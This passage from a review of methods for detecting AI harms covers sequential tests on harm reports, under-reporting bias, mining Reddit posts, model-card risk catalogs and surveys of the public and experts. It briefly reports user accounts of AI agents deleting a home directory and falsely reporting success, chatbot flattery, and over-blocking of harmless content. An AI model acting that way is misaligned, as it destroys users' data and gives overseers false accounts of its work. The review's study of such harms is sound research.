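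Raising β from 1.2 to 1.8 made the betting test take up to 26 times longer to raise an alarm, and in one ordering it raised none within 40,000 reports. The researchers therefore recommend starting with a low β and retesting the same data at higher values, which is mathematically valid. The first alarm shows the administrator where to look, and the highest β that still produces one gives a better idea of how serious the harm is.

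The simulated applicants were unusually willing to complain. In practice, perhaps one wronged applicant in a hundred would send a report. If everyone became equally less likely to report, that wouldn't bias the test, but collecting 638 reports could take years.

### What the researchers knew in advance

Both experiments started with a harm that others had discovered. The vaccine test used only reports that mentioned myocarditis, and the mortgage test defined harm in line with The Markup's investigation. Dai, Gradu and colleagues reply that doctors' case studies in early 2021 could have prompted an administrator to look at myocarditis. This is plausible, but it weakens the claim that the method is fast, because an administrator who started looking in April couldn't have acted on an alarm dated 22 February.

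An administrator could instead test every symptom at once. With 1,000 symptoms and 29 groups, the threshold would be 12.6, and the earlier example would need about 85 reports of the symptom instead of 38. This is practical for vaccines because VAERS already sorts symptoms into standard terms. But chatbot users may describe problems that nobody has named, and the test can only count reports that fit an existing category. Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, have since tried to monitor posts about ChatGPT without naming the harm first.

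The researchers also estimated some of the population shares. The government data gave vaccination rates by age and by sex, but not for young men, so the researchers multiplied the two shares. This is accurate only if men make up the same proportion of vaccinated people at every age. An estimate that is a fifth too low inflates the group's apparent over-representation by 25%, as over-reporting with b = 1.25 would.

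The researchers consider this a standard estimation problem, and for mortgages they are probably right, because American lenders must give the government data on who applies. Estimating each group's share of a chatbot's users would be much harder, because even the company may not know the users' race or age.

### When publicity changes who reports

The test can mislead even with correct population shares if news coverage makes one group report more readily. In *A cluster analysis of serious adverse event reports*, Ward, Thorsen and colleagues (2019) studied 963 Danish reports of serious health problems after vaccination against human papillomavirus (HPV), which can cause cervical cancer. The authorities received 305 of these between September 2009 and the end of 2014, and 658 between January 2015 and July 2017, more than four times as many per month. A television documentary about girls who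 had fallen ill came out in March 2015, and 64 reports arrived in a single week that December. The European Medicines Agency had concluded the month before that the evidence didn't support a causal link with the syndromes people were most worried about.

The increase was uneven. Reports about girls vaccinated between 11 and 17 tripled, from 130 to 395, while reports about women vaccinated as adults rose from 165 to 238. The girls' share of all reports went from 43% to 60%. If their share of vaccinated people had stayed the same, this would have looked like a 40% rise in their relative risk. But the vaccinated population was also getting younger, so publicity explains only part of the shift, and the reports alone can't show how much.

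More reports after publicity may also bring the count closer to the true number of incidents. Police reports of violence against women in Italy rise after a widely covered killing, and *Public salience mobilizes nationwide responses to violence against women* attributes the rise mainly to the reporting of previously hidden violence. An administrator who discounted every surge after a news story would discount these genuine reports too.

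The dates in the reports can help the administrator work out what happened. In Denmark, the median time between the start of a symptom and the report rose from 306 days to 973. The long delays suggest that many people were reporting old problems after hearing about the controversy. A new fault in a product should instead produce reports of recent problems. An AI reporting system could ask when the problem occurred and run the test separately on recent cases.

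Dai, Gradu and colleagues defend their method mainly by arguing that the administrator doesn't need to know each group's reporting rate, only a limit, β, on how far it could exceed the average. If a finding holds at a higher β, people with a wider range of beliefs about reporting rates can accept it. In the later paper on reporting systems, Dai and colleagues accept that biased or manipulated reports could make the data unusable, and suggest checking a subset of reports. This would reveal mistaken reports, but not people who were harmed and didn't report it.

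### Measuring how readily people report

Cities rely on the public to report potholes and fallen trees, so they have studied for years the residents who don't report them. A neighbourhood that sends few reports may have few fallen trees or residents who seldom report them, and the number of reported trees doesn't show which. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, showed how to measure reporting rates from duplicate reports. Once one person has reported a fallen tree, the city knows it is there, so how quickly further reports arrive shows how readily people in that neighbourhood report.

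Suppose ten fallen trees each stay in place for 20 days after the first report, and residents send 40 more reports about them. That is 40 reports in 200 tree-days, or 0.2 per tree per day, so the first report of a newly fallen tree should take about five days on average. Liu and colleagues applied this method to New York's street trees and found that reports arrived three times as fast in downtown Manhattan as in Queens, even for similar problems. Reporting was faster where residents were richer, whiter and more likely to be college graduates.

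A difference of this size weakens the β/b result. If half the population reports three times as readily as the other half, the first half reports at 1.5 times the average rate. The paper's example then gives a relative risk of at least 1.17 instead of 1.4. The direction of the difference is a more serious problem, because if people complain about AI systems in the same pattern as they complain about trees, the test will detect harm to well-off groups more easily than harm to poor ones.

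The duplicate method would work for some AI faults, such as a chatbot outage that thousands of people notice, but not for a refused loan, because only one person experiences each refusal.

Inspections offer another way to measure reporting. In *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks*, Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 9.6 million New York reports and about a million city inspections, leaving out inspections that a report had probably triggered. The model's predictions of actual conditions correlated with inspectors' ratings 5.3 times as strongly as predictions from reports alone. The study also confirmed that richer, whiter and more educated neighbourhoods report more when conditions are the same.

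A hospital could copy this by having clinicians check a random sample of its AI scribe's notes, including notes that nobody complained about. Comparing the errors they find with the complaints would give an estimate of ρ_G for each group of patients or doctors, and a measurement would replace the guess about b. An outside organisation would find this much harder because it would need the hospital's permission to see the notes.

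Where inspections are impossible, an administrator could borrow the technique of negative controls from vaccine research. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* (Schuemie, Bu and colleagues, 2022) examined health records after swine flu vaccination and listed 93 outcomes that the vaccine almost certainly didn't cause, such as a bruised toe. Any apparent effect on these outcomes reveals a bias in the method, which researchers can then subtract. Collecting more data would make the estimate look more precise without removing the bias. In the paper's example, correcting for this bias mattered more than correcting for repeated checking.

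At a bank, complaints about a website failure that affected every applicant equally could serve as a negative control. If older applicants make up 20% of applicants but send 30% of those complaints, they probably complain about 1.5 times as readily as average. The administrator could then use 1.5 as a starting point for b. People may complain differently about a broken website and a refused loan, so several controls would be better than one.

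## Finding harms in what people post online

People who have nowhere official to report a problem with an AI product often describe it online. Many post on Reddit, a website made up of more than 100,000 active forums called subreddits. They write without being recruited or given a form to fill in, so they can raise problems that a researcher would not have thought to ask about. But it is hard to find the relevant posts among millions of others and work out what they have in common.

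In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used a language model for this work. They did the research at Google with Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, an inexpensive Google model, and the computing cost about $3,500.

### From posts to a list of harms

The researchers wrote a prompt defining what counts as a harm from AI for the model, and tested it on posts they had labelled by hand. They ran the prompt on a sample of posts from May and June 2026 to find the 1,000 subreddits where such harms came up most often. They then collected 5.7 million posts written in these subreddits between January 2025 and June 2026. The model classified 575,000 of them as being about AI harm.

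For each of these posts, the model wrote a short summary and recorded six details, including who suffered the harm, who was using the AI and how serious the writer seemed to think the harm was. Two researchers compared 100 summaries with the original posts and found that 93 described a harm that was in the post and 96 included the main one. The model was worst at identifying who was using the AI, which it got right in eight of the 12 posts they checked.

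To build the taxonomy, the model extracted 1.6 million short phrases, such as "API token leaks", from the summaries and merged similar ones until about 43,000 remained. It then sorted the 20,000 most common into 12 categories and 47 subcategories, without using an existing taxonomy. Finally, it gave each post every label that fit, so the numbers below add up to more than 575,000.

| Category | Posts | Largest subcategory |
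|---|---|---|
| User frustration | 259,820 | Minor annoyances |
| Errors and made-up information | 94,005 | Ignoring instructions |
| Psychological distress | 82,024 | Anxiety about AI |
| Technical failures | 80,345 | Bugs and crashes |
| Platform rules and moderation | 77,704 | Blocking harmless content |
| Privacy | 73,815 | Exposure of personal information |
| Bias and unfairness | 70,157 | Treatment of gig workers |
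| Financial harm | 65,094 | Job losses |
| Autonomous agents and devices | 50,670 | Faulty smart devices and robots |
| Misleading content | 45,170 | Deepfakes |
| Cybersecurity | 14,181 | Tricking a model with hidden instructions |
| Copyright and creative work | 9,157 | Copying an artist's style |

An earlier Reddit study fixed its categories in advance. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI*, sorted 4,438 posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots under the seven qualities that NIST expects of trustworthy AI, such as safety and fairness. Fixed categories make products easier to compare. For example, privacy was a particular concern in discussions of Gemini, and security in discussions of Claude. But a new kind of harm would have had to go under one of the seven headings.

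Rowe and colleagues' method can create new headings, but only for harms that many people describe. More than half of the merged phrases were too rare to reach the final sorting, and these could easily have included a new and serious harm.

### How many of the posts are about harm

Two researchers checked the filter on 50 posts that the model had marked as harm and 50 that it had rejected. Thirty-five of the marked posts were about AI harm, a precision of 0.70. The model had wrongly rejected one of the other 50, so it had found 35 of the 36 harm posts in the sample, a recall of 0.97.

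If the same precision holds for all 575,000 posts, about 400,000 are about harm. A sample of 50 is small, so the true number could plausibly be between 320,000 and 465,000.

The recall of 0.97 doesn't apply to the full collection, because half of the sample consisted of marked posts, while the model marked only a tenth of the 5.7 million. If it wrongly rejected one in 50 of the remaining 5.1 million, it missed about 100,000 harm posts, and its recall was nearer 0.80. This estimate is also rough, because it is based on a single wrongly rejected post. Rowe and colleagues accepted more false alarms in order to miss fewer unusual harms, which is sensible for discovering kinds of harm but makes the total a poor measure of how much harm there is.

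A post can also pass the filter without describing much harm. The model labelled 45% of the posts as user frustration, and 99,458 posts as minor annoyances or inconveniences. Some of these posts also described more serious harm, since people whose accounts have been hacked are usually frustrated too. Rowe and colleagues accept that many of the complaints are routine and should matter less to policymakers.

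The study also counts fear as harm if the writer is clearly distressed. Anxiety about AI accounts for half of the posts on psychological distress. Someone who lies awake worrying that AI will take their job is suffering, but there may be no particular system for a developer to fix.

### Comparison with an expert taxonomy

The researchers compared their Reddit taxonomy with the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository. They judged that it fully covered 13, partly covered 8 and did not cover 3: concentration of power, environmental damage, and the welfare and rights of AI systems. In one partly covered subdomain, the taxonomy included cyberattacks but not weapons development.

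Some posts mentioned the missing subjects, but too few to form a subcategory. More than 70% of the posts were about harm to the writer, and hardly anyone can trace environmental damage or a shift in political power to a chatbot they used.

Rowe and colleagues' taxonomy includes grief when a company discontinues an AI companion, which has no counterpart in MIT's taxonomy. They also name three other harms as missing from MIT's: unfair treatment of gig workers by algorithms, products that use people's data for training without consent, and the extra work caused by adopting AI too early. This overstates the difference, because their own comparison places the matching Reddit subcategories under broader MIT headings, such as declining job quality.

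The extra detail is still useful because it can show a company what to fix. One delivery worker accepted an order at 2.45pm, was told to collect it by 2.43pm, and then lost points for being late. The label "declining job quality" is too broad to identify that fault. The four privacy subcategories also need different remedies. For example, a chatbot that reveals one customer's code to another has a security fault, and an app that turns data sharing back on after every update has a consent problem.

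### Three changes over 18 months

Rowe and colleagues illustrated different patterns with three harms whose share of the posts had grown. Worries about the privacy and security of AI agents, which can act on a user's computer, rose steeply in early 2026 as these products spread. One user returned to find that an agent had deleted their entire home directory. Others described agents that reported success when they had done nothing.

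Complaints about exaggerated claims for AI grew more steadily. Many came from workers whose managers didn't know what AI could do but had told them to use it. The workers then had to correct its output.

The 8,477 posts about grief over AI companions, about 1.5% of the total, peaked in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o permanently. Smaller peaks followed changes at Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters. One person wrote of a grief that "lives in a little corner of my heart". Another rejected the idea of an AI friend but missed the old model's tone.

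The match between the bursts and the companies' announcements is convincing. The gradual increases are harder to interpret because the researchers chose their 1,000 subreddits using posts from the last two months of the period. A forum that was full of complaints in early 2025 but quiet by 2026 could be missing from the sample, which would make harm seem to grow faster than it did.

### An early warning about emotional use

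Rowe and colleagues say their method can reveal a problem within days, but they ran it in August 2026, after the events it picked up. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues tested whether monitoring could have given a warning at the time. They studied 137,154 posts from the subreddit r/ChatGPT between December 2022 and November 2025. They used software to look for recurring themes, and a language model to name the themes and label the posts.

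Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy or emotional support rose from 0.7% of the total in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. Posts about feeling attached to it rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. Both began rising around the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. The researchers don't claim that the model caused the increases, since OpenAI made other changes at about the same time, including giving ChatGPT a memory.

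The two groups overlapped surprisingly little, with only 364 posts about both therapy and attachment. People writing about therapy mentioned privacy more than twice as often as average, while those who felt attached complained more about recent declines in quality.

To imitate live monitoring, the researchers ran a sequential test on the posts in date order, as in the vaccine experiment, to detect themes that had grown by more than 5% over their earlier level. The test would have raised an alert about therapy on 29 October 2024, six months before complaints about GPT-4o led OpenAI to withdraw an update.

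This result is promising, but it benefited from hindsight because the researchers picked the therapy theme by hand, knowing that it had become important. When they used the themes found in the first 16 weeks of posts, they got no alert about therapy. A test for gratitude towards ChatGPT would have raised an alert at about the same time as the therapy test, but it's unclear what anyone would have done in response. OpenAI had also noted signs of emotional attachment in its August 2024 system card for GPT-4o, so the therapy alert would mainly have shown that a known concern was growing.

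More emotional use also doesn't necessarily mean more harm. A fifth of the posts about therapy alone told a story of ChatGPT's positive impact, compared with 1.8% of all posts. Someone would still have had to read the posts to find out who was being harmed.

### What private chats can add

Users' private chats give a developer a much larger record than public posts do. Dai, Garcia and colleagues cite a 2025 paper from OpenAI's economics team, which found that 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship or social and emotional issues. Of the 1,332 complaints about GPT-5 in the week after its release, at least 406 (30.5%) involved emotional use. Neither figure measures the share of users who were harmed, but together they suggest that a use can account for few messages and still matter a great deal to the people who send them.

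Chat logs mostly show what people do with a product, but they sometimes also contain evidence of harm. *Who's in Charge?* analyses 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. About 0.048% showed signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief, and 0.018% that a user had acted against their own values. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent partners, relatives or others messages that Claude had written or helped them write, and many regretted it, typically with comments like "I should have listened to my own intuition".

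These rates are probably too low, as the researchers acknowledge, because someone who regrets taking a chatbot's advice may never go back to tell it. Most users who had adopted distorted beliefs still held them. In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential to mislead or disempower the user got more thumbs-up than average. A developer that relied on ratings could therefore mistake a harmful conversation for a good one.

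Logs have a great advantage over posts because they give a rate per conversation, but they leave out people who never typed anything. In one of the Reddit posts, a patient whose clinic uses AI to take notes worried about errors in their medical records but was afraid that refusing would annoy the doctors, and the note-taking tool's own data would not reveal these concerns.

Researchers can also ask people for their chats. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan agreed to donate their full chat histories, and software on their devices removed names and contact details before the upload. A study like this could ask the donors which conversations had harmed them.

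### Who posts, and about what

Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. Still, first-time posters write about half of each day's posts on r/ChatGPT, so a few enthusiasts don't dominate it. But posts rarely give the writer's age or race, so it is very hard to tell from Reddit whether an AI system treats one group worse than another.

Some faults also attract more posts than others. In their paper on reporting systems, Dai and colleagues note that GPT-4o's flattery affected all kinds of users and was easy to turn into a funny or alarming example. A scribe that gets the name of one rare drug wrong would attract much less attention. People stop posting about things they have got used to. Posts about programming with ChatGPT became less common as the practice became routine, so a fall in complaints doesn't prove that a problem has gone away.

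Some posts aren't a person's own account. Long, poetic passages that appear to be AI-written grew from 1.0% of r/ChatGPT posts in January 2023 to 6.8% in April 2025. They may reveal something about the people who chose to share them, but a monitoring system could easily misclassify a chatbot's story as a user's experience. Other posts may be advertisements. One of Rowe and colleagues' examples of a privacy concern praises a shopping tool at length before mentioning a hesitation about card details, and it reads rather like a promotion.

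### Using people's words without asking

Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that posting publicly is not the same as consenting to research, but argue that studies of public, pseudonymous posts don't normally need an ethics review. As precautions, they paraphrase their examples, plan to release summaries instead of the original posts, and use a service that does not train models on the data. The review board for the r/ChatGPT study classified it as not involving human subjects, and most of the sample posts in that study are invented.

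These steps make it harder to find a writer by searching for their words, but the writer still might not have agreed to this use of their post. One person in the Google study had told a chatbot about intrusive thoughts, deleted the account, and was terrified that the chats would leak. Another was horrified that a company had trained AI on two years of their posts. Both then became examples in a paper by an AI developer's researchers. A summary in a published dataset can also remain available after the writer deletes the original post.

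*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) surveyed people and found that their views on sharing chatbot conversations depended mainly on conditions such as consent and anonymity. The survey was about private chats, where people probably expect more privacy than on Reddit, but a Reddit post about a mental health crisis can be just as sensitive. Researchers can't ask permission from all 89,346 people who wrote the r/ChatGPT posts. They could at least tell the moderators of the subreddits they study about the research, and ask individuals before using their stories as examples.

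Whether any of this is participation depends on what the writers knew and wanted. People who complained publicly about losing GPT-4o were often trying to change OpenAI's mind, and the company briefly brought the model back. Users who ask whether anyone else has had the same problem are also investigating it together. But most of the writers in these studies didn't know that researchers would use their posts, and they had no chance to correct a summary or choose what to do about the problem. Birhane and colleagues would not call that participation, and Rowe and colleagues say their method can't replace participatory research. A developer that only studies such posts is observing affected people without consulting them.

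## What each approach finds and what it misses

Threat models, surveys, individual reports and online posts all produce lists of AI harms. If two methods each produced a list for the same system, we could easily check which harms each had missed. Researchers have instead compared lists that cover thousands of systems, so their results take more care to interpret.

### What developers write about their own models

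Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, compared the risks that developers describe with those in research and in the news. For developers' views they used model cards, which people attach to AI models they share and which usually cover a model's purpose and limitations. In July 2024 they collected 461,181 cards from Hugging Face. A keyword search found sections on risks or limitations in 64,116 of them (14%).

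About 85% of those sections had no real content. In 52,983 of them, the developer had left in the template text that asks for a description of the risks. About 2% of all cards (9,668) named an actual risk, down from about 13% in October 2022. The share fell even though more developers were naming risks by 2024, because the total number of cards had grown fourteenfold.

The 9,668 cards contained 37,401 mentions of risks, including repeats. The researchers used GPT-4o to sort these into the seven categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, and did the same with the 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database in January 2025. To represent researchers' views, they used the 967 risks then in the repository, which the repository's team had already sorted by hand.

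| Category | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | – | 27% |
| System safety, failures and limitations | 37% | – | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Over-reliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

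The paper's text doesn't give researchers' shares for the first two categories, but the other five add up to 60%, so these two together make up about 40%.

Developers' main concerns, bias and technical failure, account for 81% of what they mention and 51% of recorded incidents. Their largest gap is malicious use. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone make up 15% of incidents. One card for a text-to-video model lists the risk "outputs realistic faces". A reader could guess at deepfake scams from that phrase, but it omits who would deceive whom and how, which a threat model would include.

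Researchers mention malicious use at a rate closer to its share of the incidents, but they mention socioeconomic and environmental harm far more often than it appears in the news. Rao and colleagues defend this emphasis as foresight, because such harms develop slowly and are hard to trace. That is plausible, but it means the incidents can't show whether the researchers are right.

The paper describes malicious use and misinformation as blind spots for both groups. The evidence is strong that developers overlook malicious use, but weaker for the other cases. The share for misinformation is 10% among developers and 13% among incidents, a small difference given that GPT-4o agreed with the repository's human labels only 83% of the time. The paper's figures also contradict its introduction, which describes malicious use and misinformation as the largest share of incidents. Together they make up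 35%, well behind bias and technical failure.

### What the shares can't show

The 4% comes from model cards on Hugging Face, where anyone can share a model, so it doesn't show that leading AI companies neglect malicious use. Their safety frameworks have almost the opposite emphasis. For example, two of Anthropic's four thresholds concern weapons. But these companies concentrate on kinds of malicious use that hardly appear in the news. Practically all of the 22% of incidents that involve malicious use are fraud, manipulation, disinformation or surveillance, and almost none involve weapons or cyberattacks.

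The researchers' column comes from *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), which collected broad lists of risks and left out documents about a single category of risk or a single sector, such as a paper entirely about deepfake fraud. The 17% for malicious use therefore shows how much of their space general lists give to the subject, and doesn't measure how much research there is on it. The repository has grown since the comparison, to 1,725 risks from 74 documents.

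Incidents collected from the news differ from reports by affected people. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) coded 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and a similar collection. They explain that sensational stories such as deepfakes get plenty of coverage, while companies have little reason to publish faults they find during development, and students who use AI against the rules hide it. Gradual harm is also largely missing. In MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, socioeconomic and environmental harm never accounts for more than three incidents in a year.

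The ranking of incident types can also change. Discrimination and toxicity came first in Rao and colleagues' data. But a later count by the AI Incident Database, which used a different automated classification, listed 283 incidents of malicious use, 261 of system failure and 219 of discrimination and toxicity.

Finally, the shares measure how often a risk is mentioned, not how likely it is. Each column adds up to about 100%, so writing more about one risk lowers the share of the others. If a card lists nine kinds of bias and one kind of fraud, fraud gets 10%, even if the developer has thought about it carefully. Copying distorts the shares further, because one popular card's wording can count many times. The incident column also ignores severity. A fatal accident would count no more than an incident it includes in which an image search showed a Barbie doll as the first female "CEO".

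### What users notice

Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison lacks the views of users and affected communities. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues collected some of these views in a survey for *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026). In August 2025 they recruited 960 Americans through Prolific and asked them to imagine using an invented chatbot called Waso.

The survey had 24 scenarios, most of them taken from real incidents. Each illustrated one of 12 ways generative AI can fail, such as making things up, collecting data improperly or helping someone do harm. Eight specialists checked that the scenarios matched the intended failures, and the team moved two scenarios to a different category after the specialists disagreed. Half the participants read only what the user was trying to do and said what might go wrong. The other half also read what did go wrong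 and said how likely it was. Everyone then described a possible consequence. The survey had 48 versions, and only about 20 people saw each one.

Participants mostly noticed faults they could see on the screen. When they had to imagine what might go wrong, 27.8% of answers described poor output and 26.7% described invented information. They rarely mentioned malicious use or improper data collection, though both are common in reported incidents.

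Participants may be aware of malicious use but not think of it when answering an open question. Most scenarios put the participant in the role of the user, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that this may have discouraged people from imagining a user who does harm. When the survey described misuse and other problems with how people use AI, participants tended to rate these as more likely than other failures. A reporting form whose only question is "What went wrong?" could also fail to prompt people to mention misuse.

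The scenarios also brought out harms that people had not mentioned when asked about AI in general. In response to the general question, people mentioned job losses (12.8%), the environment (11.6%) and the loss of creativity or critical thinking (10.4%). But people who imagined asking Waso for a recipe for a friend with a nut allergy thought of bodily injury, whether or not they had read that the recipe contained nuts.

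Participants rated physical harm as less likely than other kinds of harm. This may be accurate, since physical harm is rarer in incident data. People may also take more care when the stakes are high. One participant said they asked AI for recipes but would not do so for someone with an allergy.

The sample limits how far these results apply. About 93% of participants already used generative AI, and most viewed it favourably. There were few people who avoid AI but live with its effects, like the London patient with the false diagnosis.

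### What specialists expect

Experts give a very different picture when asked about the worst outcomes for society. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The study recruited 272 experts in 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

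The experts considered the 24 subdomains in MIT's taxonomy, each rating only the ones they knew about. For each risk, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the following five years. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or comparable damage to something like democracy. They did this twice, once assuming that current practices continued and once assuming practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. These five risks had the highest average severity:

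| Risk | Severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, current practices | Chance with practical efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Under current practices, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If these risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be at least 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because one disaster could fall under several of the risks, or one disaster could lead to another.

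The percentages are also hard to interpret because the definition of catastrophe equates $100 billion in losses with a million deaths, or $100,000 per death. An expert who expected very costly cybercrime could therefore predict a catastrophe without expecting anyone to die. Saeri and colleagues accept that their thresholds may not be equivalent. They also note that people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be unusually worried, and that subject specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than proven forecasters do. The ranking is probably more useful than the percentages, although the top five are almost tied.

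The ranking of over-reliance and unsafe use depended heavily on the question the experts were asked. This risk ranked eighth when they chose the three that worried them most, but 20th by severity. Part of the reason may be that the severity scale covered ten areas of harm, such as financial loss and privacy, but not psychological harm, so it can easily miss the harm to someone who becomes dependent on a chatbot.

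### Comparing the public with the experts

The two studies agree most closely on who should deal with the risks. In the public survey, 48.9% of participants named governments or regulators, 46.7% named AI companies and 11.6% named users. The experts also gave the most responsibility to governments and developers of general-purpose AI, and considered users and other affected people the most vulnerable. The figures can't be compared directly, because the public answered an open question while the experts rated each group from 1 to 5.

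Participants' and experts' views on likelihood are not comparable. Participants judged whether something like a bad recipe or a false news story would happen in everyday life, while the experts judged the worst harm to society over five years. So participants who considered physical harm relatively unlikely did not contradict experts who put weapons near the top. The experts also gave inequality and unemployment an 11% chance of catastrophe, even with practical efforts to reduce the risk. That figure is close to the 12.8% of participants who mentioned job losses only by coincidence, since it is a probability rather than a share of people.

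Both studies suggest that false information deserves attention, and that some members of the public share the experts' concern about the environment. But the public never rated the experts' list. A fair comparison would give both groups the same scenarios and scales, and include people who don't use AI.

### How many people suffer before a report arrives

Opinions about risk can't show which harms a reporting system would detect. A simple calculation gives a first answer:

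*expected reports = users × harm rate × reporting rate*

Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users and seriously harms one in 100,000 of them each year, or 100 people. If 1% of those people report the harm, the administrator can expect one report a year, with a 37% chance of receiving none. For systems that also affect people who don't use them, the calculation should include everyone exposed.

| People exposed | Harmed in a year | Share who report | People harmed | Expected reports |
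|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 100 | 1 |
| 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 20% | 100 | 20 |
| 10 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 10,000 | 100 |
| 20,000 | 1 in 100 | 1% | 200 | 2 |

A larger system or a more common harm produces reports faster, but only a higher reporting rate reduces the number of people harmed per report. That number is 1 divided by the reporting rate, or 100 people at a rate of 1%. The betting test described earlier needed about 38 reports to flag a group that sent 40% of them, and by then about 3,800 people would have been harmed. Those reports would take 38 years to arrive in the first row of the table and less than five months in the fourth.

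One report can be enough if the harm is serious and the cause is clear, as when a chatbot gives someone a poisonous recipe. Genuine reports of vaguer problems are harder to distinguish from mistaken ones. If one user in 10,000 mistakenly reports a similar problem, the administrator of the 10-million-user chatbot gets 1,000 mistaken reports along with the genuine one. The formula uses an average reporting rate, so comparisons between groups still need the correction for unequal reporting.

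A similar calculation applies to advance testing. The number of tests needed for a 95% chance of seeing a fault at least once is roughly 3 divided by the fault's rate, assuming that the tests resemble real use and the tester recognises the fault. With 450 notes, the scribe developer therefore had about a 95% chance of catching a fault that affects one note in 150, but only about a 4% chance of catching one that affects one note in 10,000.

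A developer would need to run about 300,000 test conversations to be likely to see a fault that occurs once in 100,000. It can run that many automatically without hurting anyone, but somebody must first think of the fault and find a way for software to detect it. Reports from affected people don't require either step.

### Matching the method to the harm

Which method works depends on how often the harm occurs, whether victims notice it and can trace it to one system, how long it takes to appear, and whether anyone can reverse it. The table gives rough judgements for seven examples.

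| Harm | Frequency | Does the victim notice? | Delay | Traceable to one system? | Reversible? | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A scribe invents a symptom | Common | The doctor may; the patient rarely | Minutes to years | Yes | If someone catches it early | Tests on transcripts, then doctors' reports and checks of notes |
| A loan algorithm treats one group worse | Fairly common | The refusal, but not the pattern | Days | Usually, through the bank | Partly | Aggregated reports and the bank's records |
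| A chatbot encourages a delusion | Rare | Relatives often notice first | Weeks or months | Yes | Sometimes | Relatives' reports and donated chats |
| A criminal imitates a relative's voice | Uncommon | Yes, after paying | Days | Seldom | Seldom | Threat models, with police and bank reports |
| A company trains on private messages | Unknown | No | Months or years | Seldom | Hardly | Inspections with access to the data |
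| AI pushes down pay in a trade | Widespread | The loss, but not always the cause | Years | No | Slowly | Labour statistics and surveys of workers |
| A model helps someone build a biological weapon | Extremely rare | Too late | Unknown | Perhaps | No | Threat models and tests before release |

Individual reports work best for the first two harms because these harms occur often enough to produce a pattern, and people can usually name the organisation responsible. Testing before release still helps with both.

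Reports of harm are harder to collect from people who don't use the AI. In the 499 incidents that Li and colleagues studied, most of the harm fell on these people. Malicious use appeared in 198 incidents, often through deepfakes, while invented information was the failure most often linked to harm to users. A feedback button would therefore miss most victims of malicious use. A victim of voice cloning is more likely to call a bank or the police, and may never find out which company's model the criminal used.

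Reports about a single system can't capture slow, widespread harms, however many people complain. A translator whose income has fallen by a third may blame AI in general, a particular client or a weak economy. The taxonomy built from Reddit posts shows the same limit, since it had no category for environmental damage or concentration of power. Threat models for one product also miss these harms, because many products cause them together. To detect these harms, researchers have to compare trades, regions or years, and they can use workers' accounts to decide what to measure.

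Learning from victims is enough only when the harm can be largely reversed. A bank can reopen a hundred wrongful refusals after discovering a pattern, though the applicants will have suffered some harm by then. Reports of an engineered pandemic would come too late. For harms like that, a threat model is worth having even if it is often wrong, as long as the burden of the resulting safeguards is much smaller than the harm.

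Assessing some harms requires both methods. Fraud victims, for example, can report which tricks worked on them, and developers could use those reports to replace some of the guesses in their threat models.

### The comparison nobody seems to have run

No published study appears to have tested both approaches on the same deployed system. Rao and colleagues compared categories across different systems, and Rowe and colleagues compared Reddit posts with a general list of risks. Dai, Gradu and colleagues replayed reports about harms that others had already found. Even for AI scribes, the developer's test and the survey of GPs covered different products.

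An AI scribe would be a good first case for comparing the two approaches, because clinicians can check its notes against recordings. Before release, the developer would list the harms it expected and how often it expected each to occur, and give a dated copy to an outside body. The hospital would then collect reports from doctors, patients and anyone who received a letter based on the notes. Separately, clinicians would check a random sample of notes against the recordings and follow up some patients to look for harms missing from both the developer's list and the reports.

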